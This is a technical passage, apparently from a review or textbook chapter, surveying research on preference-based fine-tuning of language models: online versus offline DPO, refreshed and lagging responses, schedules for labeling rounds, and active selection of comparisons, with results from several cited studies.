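Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The ratio of their probabilities has grown fourfold, so the term in parentheses is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or 0.14. The predicted probability that the chosen response wins is 53%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had instead become half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Both would then have lost probability to responses outside the pair, and the loss doesn't depend on which responses gained it.

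### Refreshing the responses during training

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. One copy, the generator, generated responses, and the team trained another copy on them. Every $s$ updates, they copied the trained weights into the generator. Every response therefore came from the current policy when $s = 1$, and from the starting model when the weights were never copied.

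For chat, the team used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. An off-the-shelf reward model scored the responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one.

The team tested the chat models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge, here a version of GPT-4, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The win rates are corrected for length because such judges tend to favor long answers. Math500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

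| Generator refreshed | AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 updates | Too unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% | Not tested |
| Every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Refreshing every 10 updates raised the chat win rate by 28 points, and refreshing ten times as often added only 1.5 more. The run with $s = 5$ did slightly worse than the run with $s = 10$, so the differences among the refreshed runs may be mostly noise. The standard errors, 1.0 to 1.6 points, include variation in testing but not variation between training runs. When GPT-4o was the judge, win rates were lower, but the gap between refreshed and unrefreshed runs was still about 20 points.

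The choice of algorithm mattered less. The team also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. With fresh responses at every update, GRPO reached 75.2% on chat and 58.1% on Math500.

The chat comparison is cleaner than the math one because, in the refreshed math runs, the team updated the reference model along with the generator, while the unrefreshed run kept the original reference model. When the team left the reference model fixed during online math training, responses became extremely short and the reward on held-out problems fell. Some of the five-point gain on Math500 may therefore come from the newer reference model.

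Refreshing also helped much more on chat than on mathematics. The chat runs used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the math runs, so the starting model's responses would have become irrelevant sooner.

The evidence for the chat gain is also limited because no people judged the results. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and the refreshed policies learned to write them. The team tried to offset this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to test. The fully online chat model also got worse at mathematics, dropping from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500, and its chat win rate doesn't reflect that decline.

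### From a reward model to human labelers

The results don't cover the refresh intervals that matter most for human labeling. The chat runs lasted 1,500 updates, so a refresh every 10 updates meant 150 batches of new responses. A project with six labeling rounds over the same run would refresh every 250 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues have no chat result between a refresh every 10 updates and no refresh at all, because training with a refresh every 100 updates ($s = 100$) was too unstable with their settings. At that interval, the policy went through all 1,000 prompts about three times between refreshes.

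Even a complete set of intervals would not show how often people must label. A reward model scores a response immediately, while people may need days or weeks to label a batch, and the policy must either wait for those labels or continue training without them. A fixed reward model also scores every new response using only what it learned before the run, so a refresh adds no information about what people want, whereas new human labels could correct the reward model's errors.

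Frequent labeling rounds could therefore help more than these results suggest. But they could also help less, because a team with an accurate reward model can label once and then refresh the responses as often as it likes. PPO with offline labels already works this way, but DPO on human comparisons can't, since every new pair needs a human label. Only experiments with newly collected labels can show which effect is larger.

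### Rival explanations for the gap

The advantage of online training was puzzling because online and offline methods can start from the same labels. An offline method trains the policy directly on the labels, while an online method uses them to train a preference model, which then evaluates the policy's new responses. But the preference model contains no information about people beyond what was in the labels.

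In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested five possible explanations for that gap. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human labelers with a "gold" model, which had 11 billion parameters. It relabeled four datasets: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users rate models. The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with a loss similar to DPO's.

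At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online runs generally produced better responses than offline runs. The best online results also beat the best offline results on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. The team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the difference.

Online training might do better because it exposes the policy to a wider range of responses. To test this, the team saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. Training on them in their original order would have repeated the online run. In random order, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. So the timing of the responses mattered as well as their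 content. A little shuffling did no harm, which agrees with the later finding that a refresh every few updates is enough.

The team also tested whether low-quality data had held the offline runs back. They built new pairs from the final policy of an online run, whose answers were much better than those in the original data. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. A policy seems to learn little from excellent responses if it would hardly ever write anything like them.

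Another possibility was that preference models are better judges than policies. When the team used the policies' own probabilities to pick the winner of each pair, the policies were less accurate than the preference models. However, judging accuracy did not predict response quality. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they agreed with the gold model on slightly under half of the original pairs, compared with 60–70% for offline policies.

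The two remaining explanations for the gap were the form of the loss and the size of the policy. When the policy was trained with a simpler loss to imitate the better of two responses, the gap remained on every dataset except Chatbot Arena. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

On-policy sampling remained as an explanation for the gap between online and offline training mainly because the other explanations were ruled out. Some direct evidence also supported it, since offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. But the explanation is incomplete, because shuffled pairs did about as well as fresh ones with the imitation loss. Under that loss, the range of responses may account for much of the gap.

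Tang and colleagues also found that the winning responses in the original data became less likely during training, most of all in offline runs. The DPO loss allows this, as the halved-probability example showed. In an online run, the lost probability shifts to other responses, which the policy soon generates and the preference model judges, whereas an offline run has no such check.

### Coverage

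Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, gave this difference a mathematical form. Their theorem concerns coverage, which is good when the starting policy already gives a reasonable probability to whatever another policy might write. They measure it by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

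If a policy gives some response a 20% chance and the starting policy gives it 0.1%, $C$ is at least 200. A large $C$ means poor coverage.

With both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the starting policy's responses and $C$ depends on how well the starting policy covers other policies. DPO requires it to cover every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning requires it to cover only those within a certain KL divergence of itself, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy inside that range.

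A case with three possible answers shows how DPO can fail. Suppose the starting policy gives the first two answers a 50% chance each and never gives the third, which is nonsense. People like the first two equally, so the starting policy is the best policy. But a policy that gives the first two answers 40% each and the nonsense 20% has the same DPO loss, because both labeled answers have become 0.8 times as likely and the two terms in the loss cancel. The loss is also the same for a policy that gives the nonsense 90% and the other two answers 5% each.

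An online method samples from the policy itself, so one response in five would be nonsense. The KL penalty is infinite for a response the starting policy never gives, so training would suppress the nonsense. Real language models give nearly every response some tiny probability, but the penalty is still large. If the starting policy wrote the nonsense once in $10^{30}$ responses, a new policy that wrote it 20% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting policy.

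The online guarantee requires the reward model's scores to stay within fixed bounds, because an unlimited score for the nonsense could outweigh any finite penalty. Developers often clip or normalize scores, so this assumption is realistic. However, Song and colleagues note that $C$ can be very large even for policies at a modest KL divergence, so the guarantee may be weak in practice. Both guarantees also depend on $\varepsilon$, which new responses can reduce only if someone labels them.

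In the three-answer case, the fresh responses help without anyone judging them, because the KL penalty needs only their probabilities. The team used this idea in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on offline pairs with DPO but applies a KL penalty to unscored fresh responses. In summarization tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Part of the benefit of fresh responses may therefore require no new judgments from people or a reward model. HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO, which also scores the fresh responses.

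### Training on responses that lag behind

Accepting slightly old responses lets developers keep all their processors busy. In ordinary online training, each policy update has to wait for a new batch of responses. In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses while others update the policy, so the policy always learns from responses generated by an earlier version.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much this lag hurt performance on summarization, with a fixed reward model and a separate gold model as the judge. They generated enough responses for 1 to 64 updates at a time and trained on them before generating more. Each run had 256 updates, so the run with the longest lag generated responses only four times.

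With PPO, generating responses for two updates at a time was nearly as good as generating them for one, but generating them for more than two steadily reduced the win rate. However, all the PPO runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Older responses slowed the policy's progress along this curve but did not lower the win rate at a given KL divergence. More updates might therefore make up for some of the apparent harm.

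PPO did worse with longer lags, which seems to conflict with the good results Lanchantin and colleagues got at intervals of 10 and 100 updates. Differences in algorithm and model size may explain this. When Noukhovitch and colleagues compared algorithms, online DPO tolerated old responses best and was the only one that still learned reasonably well with 64 updates per batch. Larger policies also tolerated lag better, but larger reward models made no difference. Lanchantin and colleagues used DPO on a model with 8 billion parameters, about 20 times the size of the smallest summarization policy.

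When the lag is small, training on responses from an older version of the model saves time with little loss of quality. Asynchronous training of a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B was about 40% faster than synchronous training and reached the same quality, as rated by GPT-4.

Responses, like labels, go out of date as the policy moves, and the number of updates is a poor measure of this because it leaves out how far each update moves the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics. They independently varied the refresh interval and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the main set of runs, training was stable whenever the interval times the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed whenever it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the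 interval from 8 to 16 updates halved the highest stable learning rate.

A lower learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, the policy collapsed after 32 updates at the highest learning rate and after 320 at a tenth of that rate. Slightly lower rates kept the larger model stable for about 1,400 updates. Some policies improved before they collapsed, so a team that stopped early would have recorded a success. Most settings had only one run, but repeated runs at the longest interval collapsed at the same points.

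Developers can correct for lag with importance weights, which Ackermann and colleagues applied to old labels. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that at long lags a few responses get enormous weights and dominate the update. Their method takes smaller steps when this happens, and training remained stable with responses 128 updates old. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the damage more narrowly to updates that further suppress words already unlikely under the current policy, and finds that other old responses still contain useful information.

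Results are mixed when training lacks a strong correction for older responses. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. In *BAPO* (2025), older responses made training less stable and the policy's outputs less varied. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), however, found no overall loss on mathematics when the generator stayed fixed for 10 iterations. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method designed for old responses matched or beat on-policy GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

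Small errors in the training code can also distort these comparisons, as Pan (2026) found in *Probe the Harness*. Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems for 100 updates and refreshed the generator only after the 96th, so nearly all the responses came from the starting model. Without importance weights to correct for this, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell to 10–28%. With them, it ended at 76–79%. In a second training system, importance weighting at first appeared to fail, and rewards dropped to zero. The cause was a queue that had supplied the same batch of responses for the first 33 updates, although the logs showed the intended lag. Once every update received a new batch, the same method reached 67–68%.

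## Does labeling in more rounds produce a different model?

The experiments on sample freshness used the same scorer throughout, so they measured the value of new responses but not of new judgments. To measure the latter, a team would have to train the same starting model under two labeling schedules, keeping the labelers, prompts, training method and number of labels the same. Christiano and colleagues came close to this with games and simulated robots, where early labels alone gave much worse results. For language models, the evidence comes from four less controlled comparisons.

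Ziegler and colleagues and Bai and colleagues used human labelers. Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model instead, as did Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

| Study | Schedules compared | Labels | Source of the labels | Policy size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Offline or continuous | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | People | 774 million |
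| Bai and colleagues, controlled test | First model only, or a mix of earlier and later models | About 44,000 | People | 52 billion |
| Wolf and colleagues | One to four rounds | 1,000 per round | 7-billion-parameter reward model | 410 million |
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline, every 25,600 labels, or every 64 | Up to 200,000 | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 billion |

Ziegler's and Asghari's teams gave each schedule the same number of labels but changed the training method along with the schedule. Bai's and Wolf's teams kept the training method fixed, but their later labels were on responses from policies trained using the earlier labels.

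### Tests with human labelers

The labeling schedule made no difference in the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on either 5,000 offline or 5,000 continuous labels, and labelers preferred the continuously labeled policy in 50% of comparisons for cheerful text and 52% for descriptive text. These tasks needed few labels, since policies trained on 20,000 offline labels did hardly better than those trained on 5,000. The policies also stayed close to the pretrained model, at a KL divergence of about 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. The first few thousand labels were apparently enough to train a reward model that could score everything the policy later wrote, so additional labels had little to correct.

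In summarization, however, labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained with continuous labeling for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, with 60,000 labels under each schedule. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, and the team did not explain the discrepancy.

Each percentage comes from 1,024 texts with three labelers per text, so the choice of texts adds an error of only a point or two. Variation between training runs is a bigger problem. On Reddit posts, a continuous run with 60,000 labels won 79% of comparisons against one with 15,000, but only 40% against one with 30,000. On news, the 60,000-label run beat the 30,000-label run and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label run. More labels probably did no harm, so these reversals suggest that chance differences between training runs can shift a result by ten points or more. The advantage of continuous labeling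 is not much larger than that, although it appeared on both datasets.

The results on ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, are no more conclusive. Summaries from models trained with continuous labeling scored about 3 points higher on news and 0.1 points higher on Reddit posts, but the team acknowledged in a footnote that the gap on news could be largely noise.

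The schedules differed in more than timing. A continuous run used 20 reward models in succession, so an error peculiar to one of them had little time to influence the policy, whereas an offline run used a single reward model throughout. To track progress, the continuous runs also included comparisons of four responses, two from the current policy and two from the pretrained model. These comparisons counted toward the 60,000 labels and helped train the reward model, which therefore learned directly how new responses compared with old ones.

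Quality control probably put continuous labeling at a disadvantage. Scale AI tested its labelers by mixing in comparisons with known answers, all between responses from the pretrained model. At first, labelers could not tell these tests from real work. As the policy changed, the real responses began to look different, so a labeler could have recognized the tests and been careful only on those.

Bai and colleagues worked with a much larger model. Their labelers clearly preferred policies from the weekly rounds to policies trained only on the labels collected beforehand. But the weekly policies were also trained with about 20% more labels and better settings, and their reward model could handle conversations twice as long. The mix of labels differed too, since all 22,000 labels from the weekly rounds were about helpfulness, while nearly a third of the earlier ones came from attempts to provoke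 harmful responses.

The team ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone to remove most of these differences. It trained one policy on about 44,000 labels, all on responses from the project's first model, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning. It trained a second policy with identical settings on the same number of labels, about 15,000 each on responses from the first model, from rejection sampling and from the weekly policies. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

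Each policy in this test trained only once, so the difference should come from the labels and their prompts, apart from any luck in the two runs. The team's explanation is that the first model seldom wrote excellent responses, so a reward model trained only on its responses learned little about telling good ones from better ones. The later comparisons filled this gap, although they were harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with labelers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies.

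This is the best evidence from human labelers that labels on newer policies are more useful than the same number on an old one, but their freshness may not explain the whole gain. The pool of labelers changed during the project, and the team thought it had probably improved. The mixture also covered several kinds of model, while the other set covered one, so variety may have helped. A third policy, trained on 44,000 labels from several models of the same age, could have separated the effect of variety from that of freshness.

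The test also overstates how much labeling in rounds would help a team with only 44,000 labels. The rejection-sampling responses depended on a reward model trained on the project's first 86,000 labels, including those about harmful requests, and the weekly policies depended on even more labels. A team that split 44,000 labels into three rounds would have labeled responses from weaker policies in the second and third rounds.

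### Newer labels or more labels?

Each round usually provides more labels as well as newer ones, so a policy that improves from round to round may be benefiting only from having more labels. Wolf and colleagues designed their simulation partly to separate these effects. In each of four rounds, the simulated labeler compared responses that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The team then fitted a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most variants eight times.

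The team tried three sets of training data for the reward model: all the labels so far, only the newest 1,000, or 1,000 drawn equally from every round. Pooling all the labels produced the best policies, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, though, the pooled reward model had four times as many labels as the first round's reward model.

The variant with only the newest labels tests freshness more directly. Its first and fourth rounds used the same number of labels, the same starting policy and the same settings, but the simulated labeler had judged responses from a different policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero for policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive at the same distances. Although this variant had only four runs, they suggest that newer labels can prevent a collapse even when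 the number of labels stays the same.

These conditions made old labels especially harmful. The team set the KL penalty at 0.0001, which barely constrains a policy, and a divergence of 200 is far above the 6 to 10 of Ziegler's style policies. The first reward model also had only 1,000 labels, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than 2,000. A project that began with 100,000 labels and a stronger penalty would have much less for later rounds to correct.

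Using 1,000 labels drawn from all four rounds worked slightly better than using the newest 1,000, so the old labels were still useful. One likely reason is that the policy restarted from the original model in every round. Early in training, its responses resembled those in the first batch more than those in the newest one.

The simulation can't show whether four rounds of 1,000 labels are better than one round of 4,000, because the team did not run the single large round. The advantage of pooling all the labels over using only the newest ones is therefore evidence for keeping old labels, but little evidence about how often to collect new ones.

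Other work also supports keeping the early comparisons. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that updates the policy and the reward model in turn, using labels from models instead of people. Policies did better when the reward model trained on both early comparisons and comparisons between the updated policy and its predecessor than when it trained on either kind alone. Training on only the newer comparisons made the reward model slightly less accurate.

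Pooling labels from different months would be harmful if the labels contradicted each other. Meta saw no sign of this in *CharacterFlywheel*, where new batches of human labels did not make the reward model less accurate on older batches.

Old labels are less useful for DPO than for training a reward model, because DPO changes the policy's probability of producing the old responses, while a reward model only learns to score them. This may be why Meta used Llama 3's older batches mainly to train the reward model.

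### Starting again or carrying on

After a labeling round, developers can train the original model again using the improved reward model, or they can continue training the current policy. Bai and colleagues returned to the original model each time. Continuing was the worst choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, although it seems less wasteful.

When policies continued training from one round to the next, they overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, even though some of the new labels covered the kind of responses they were now writing. Their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that restarted training each round, with labels chosen the same way, improved in every round.

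The team attributes the failure to long optimization, which had made the policy's responses too uniform for later training to work well. PPO can only reinforce a better response if the policy sometimes produces one. Uniform responses are also less useful to label, because comparing two nearly identical answers provides little information.

As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging a policy's parameters from before and after a round and starting the next round from the average. These policies improved steadily, especially with a larger reward model. After four rounds, they were still behind the policies that had started again, and averaging could not fix the most badly overoptimized runs.

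The comparison is not quite even, because a policy that continued training from round to round had taken 24,000 PPO steps by the end, while one that restarted each round had taken 6,000. The KL penalty also measured the continued policy's distance only from where it began the current round, so its total distance could keep growing.

Ackermann and colleagues trained their policy in two or three stages without returning to the original model, and it improved at each stage. Their KL penalty was 500 times as strong as Wolf's, which probably kept the policy from overoptimizing between stages.

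Ackermann's stages used no new labels, and much of the improvement came from measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. A team that also updates this reference policy whenever new labels arrive could see the same improvement and wrongly attribute it to the labels.

Refitting the reward model more often made the results worse. The team tried intervals of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training responses, and the longest worked best. Each refit also reset PPO's value function, which predicts how much reward to expect, and the suspected cause is that short intervals gave it too little time to become accurate again. A schedule with many rounds can therefore do worse for reasons unrelated to the labels.

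If developers start again in every round, the rounds might eventually stop making a difference. Wolf and colleagues express this condition with an idea called performative stability. Let $D(\phi)$ be the prompts and responses that result from training a policy against a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and let $\ell$ be the reward model's loss. A reward model $\phi^*$ is stable if

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\,\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

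In words, developers train a policy against the reward model, label that policy's responses, fit a new reward model to those labels, and find that it is the same as the old one. Further rounds would then change nothing.

Earlier theoretical work proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is well behaved and $D$ changes only gradually with $\phi$. Reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition. With a weak KL penalty, a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. Gains in the simulation shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the process was converging.

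### Collapse in continuous training

Continuous labeling normally means continuing to train the same policy, which can fail in its own way. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that collected comparisons in batches of 64 and updated both the reward model and the policy between batches. They found that with earlier algorithms of this type, the policy improved for a while and then "tanked", meaning its win rate dropped sharply.

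Outdated labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because the simulated labeler judged the current policy's responses in every batch. Lowering the learning rate delayed the drop, and restoring a pre-drop version of the policy limited the damage, but changing the update rule worked better than either.

For a response $y$ and a rival $y'$, the new rule changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

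$$\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The gradient, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The term in parentheses sets the step size, using the reward model's estimate of the probability that $y$ would win. The team calls the small positive number $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge". A separate penalty, also used in the offline runs, keeps the policy near a running average of its recent versions.

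Suppose the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, $y$ gets a step of +0.2 and $y'$ a step of −0.2. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the steps become +0.25 and −0.15. The better response still gains relative to the worse one, but the policy now also becomes more likely to write responses like these two.

The nudge should have no effect on average if the responses are random draws from the policy, because

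$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. But when gathering feedback, the policy chose each token from its five most likely options, and the system then drew many of its training pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. The steps don't cancel under these conditions as they would with ordinary random draws, and the nudge makes the policy imitate the responses in the pairs.

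Two analyses of a similar method, AsymRE from Meta, suggest why this might help. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that AsymRE amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of an older policy's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches a similar result and adds that AsymRE suppresses bad responses less strongly. Suppressing those responses does little good when they came from a different policy.

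As with DPO, suppressing a response can also shift probability to responses that nobody has judged. This would explain why the nudge prevents a collapse, but Asghari and colleagues did not test this, and both analyses concern a different algorithm. Whatever the cause, the result of comparing labeling schedules can depend on this term. With the older update rule, a long continuous run could have ended in collapse and made frequent labeling look harmful.

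### How many labels does frequent labeling save?

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting labels. The offline run collected every label on the starting model's responses. The periodic run stopped after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and retrained both models from scratch on all the labels so far. The continuous run updated both models after every batch. The fourth run did the same, but selected the pairs to be labeled by showing the simulated labeler the two responses whose outcome was most uncertain.

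The other three arrangements all did much better than offline labeling, and the version that chose its comparisons did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that the offline run reached with 200,000.

This tenfold saving does not measure the effect of frequency alone, because the best version also selected its comparisons. Nor does it measure the effect of batched labeling. The periodic run did not label a new policy until it had used 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it was still the same as the offline run. The team writes that shorter periods work better but tested only one period length.

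The training methods differed too. The offline run used the rule without the affirmative nudge that the continuous runs had. The continuous runs also trained the policy on about four times as many response pairs per label, many with a large difference in score. The periodic run went back to the starting model every 400 batches, while the continuous runs kept training the same policy, so a difference between them could come from the labeling schedule or the starting point. The researchers developed each method separately by trial and error, so it is difficult to say how much of the gain came from the schedule.

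Fresh labels helped more when the team used a reward model. When the team updated the policy directly from the simulated choices instead, the results were only somewhat better than with offline labeling. A reward model can apply what it learns from one comparison to many unlabeled responses, so fresh labels may be more useful in systems that have one.

The paper's largest claim is a projection. The researchers fitted each method's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

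$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each method. Extending the curves, they predicted that one million labels with the best method would match one billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving.

That requires extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. The result is also very sensitive to $b$. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ labels from the other method grows as $n$ raised to the ratio of the two methods' values of $b$. For a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to become a thousandfold saving at a million, the ratio must be about 2.2. A ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at a million labels.

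The formula also assumes that enough offline labels could achieve any win rate below 100%, which theory gives reasons to doubt. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit on the gain in reward from offline labels. Under that limit, going from 200,000 labels to one billion would raise the maximum gain by only about 29%, if every labeled response were relevant to the prompt. If offline labeling levels off before matching the continuous run, frequent labeling would produce a better model, and the saving in labels would no longer be a meaningful measure.

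Human labelers would also make this schedule much slower. The full run needed 3,125 batches, and policy training had to pause for each one. If people took an hour to return 64 comparisons, the pauses alone would add up to 130 days. Even a run with 20,000 labels would spend about 13 days paused.

### Better scores and different habits

Newer labels helped in a different way in each experiment. Bai's labelers preferred the resulting policy, Wolf's policies could move farther before getting worse, and Asghari's policies reached a given win rate with fewer labels. These results do not show whether the policies also learned to give different kinds of responses. Only Ziegler and colleagues describe a clear change of that sort.

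Their offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries, while the continuously labeled one stayed accurate by mostly copying sentences from the source. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news articles. They did not publish the same count for the offline policy, so the size of the difference in accuracy is unknown.

The starting model's poor summaries may explain part of the difference. Only 6 of 30 were accurate on each dataset. At that rate, about 41% of the four-way comparisons in the offline labels would have contained no accurate summary, so labelers could only have chosen the least bad one. Once the policy began copying, continuous labeling gave labelers many more accurate summaries to choose from.

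Continuous labeling also gave labelers more chances to reward copying. They liked copied text so much that they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the continuously labeled policy's summary 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news articles. If they treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, newer labels would have strengthened the policy's habit of copying. The same labelers then judged the finished policies, so their 64% and 65% preferences for continuous labeling may partly reflect this shortcut.

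Something similar could have happened in Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds, where labelers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Another round of labeling can help when the reward model mispredicts labelers' choices, but not when the labelers keep making the same mistake. This problem can't be detected in the simulations by Wolf's and Asghari's teams, because the same model supplies the labels and evaluates the results.

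## When should a fixed budget of labels be spent, and on which responses?

A team with a budget of 50,000 labels has to decide how many to collect early, how many to save for later, and which pairs of responses to show the labelers. Experiments on labeling schedules often change these choices together, as Asghari's team did when it used the reward model's uncertainty to select pairs. Simulated robots allow a cleaner test of timing because a program can provide exactly as many labels as each schedule requires.

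### Early, late or evenly

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared three schedules for using the same total number of labels as robots learned two walking tasks and two object-handling tasks. In labeling sessions held at regular intervals, a simulated teacher compared pairs of short clips and always chose the clip that had earned more true reward. The even schedule had the same number of comparisons in every session. The front-loaded schedule started with twice as many and tapered off, while the back-loaded schedule started with half as many and grew.

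Neither uneven schedule brought a large gain in most tasks, and the team judged both less effective than the even schedule. The evidence is limited because the team published learning curves for ten runs per schedule but no numbers for the differences.

The training method may explain why timing mattered so little. The robots first explored without any labels, so even the earliest clips showed varied behavior. The method also rescored all of a robot's past experience whenever the reward model changed, so late labels could correct what the robot had learned earlier. The schedules were also not extreme. In the walking tasks, the even schedule spread the labels over ten sessions, and the front-loaded one still left many for later sessions. Christiano and colleagues had found much worse performance when every label came at the start. Together, the two experiments suggest that a team needs some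 late labels, but their exact share is less important.

Many projects, including those of Christiano's and Ziegler's teams, collect more of their labels early anyway. This is usually because the policy trains on the reward model's scores from the first step, so a poor early reward model would reinforce the wrong behavior. A team that split 10,000 labels into ten equal rounds would start with only 1,000, and the reward models of Gao and colleagues did little better than chance with that few.

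Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also train simulated robots and front-load their labels, requesting feedback most often at the start. But they collect ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons, and one of their reasons is also a reason to avoid collecting many comparisons early. When two clips are both poor, a person comparing them can at best call them equal, so the reward model never learns that both are bad. Early in training, they divide the low ratings more finely, then merge those categories once better behavior appears. Front-loading may therefore suit ratings better than comparisons.

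Xiong and colleagues compared two schedules for training a language model with about 77,000 labels. In both, a 13-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The offline run trained with DPO on all the labels at once. The other run started with 25,000 labels and used the remaining 52,000 over three iterations, in which the gold model compared the current policy's responses with the starting policy's.

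The iterated policy reached a gold score of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for the offline policy, and won 67% of their comparisons under the gold model. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 prompts, the iterated policy won 42 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 45.

Most of this gain may not depend on new labels. The researchers also trained a reward model on the offline labels and used it to judge new responses from the policy in several steps. That policy scored 2.59 without further labels from the gold model. Fresh responses alone could therefore account for 0.44 of the 0.52-point gain, although the two methods also differed in other ways. If the same holds for human labels, a team with a good reward model loses less by spending its budget early than a team that trains directly on the labeled pairs.

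### Choosing the comparisons that teach most

The value of a label also depends on which pair of responses the labeler compares. In active learning, an algorithm picks the pairs whose labels should teach the model most. Uncertainty sampling, a simple and widely used version, picks pairs that the reward model scores almost equally. Labels on these pairs tend to add more information because the reward model gives each response about a 50% chance of winning. If it gives one response a 95% chance, the label will probably confirm what it already predicts.

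A reward model may give two responses nearly equal scores because it was trained on too few similar pairs to tell them apart, or because it was trained on many and learned that people like both equally. More labels help only in the first case.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that distinguishes the two. Each pair of responses becomes a list of numbers, $z$, that describes how the two differ. The reward model is a list of weights, $\hat\theta$, so $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the first response's estimated lead over the second. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

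1. Fit $\hat\theta$ to all the labels collected so far.
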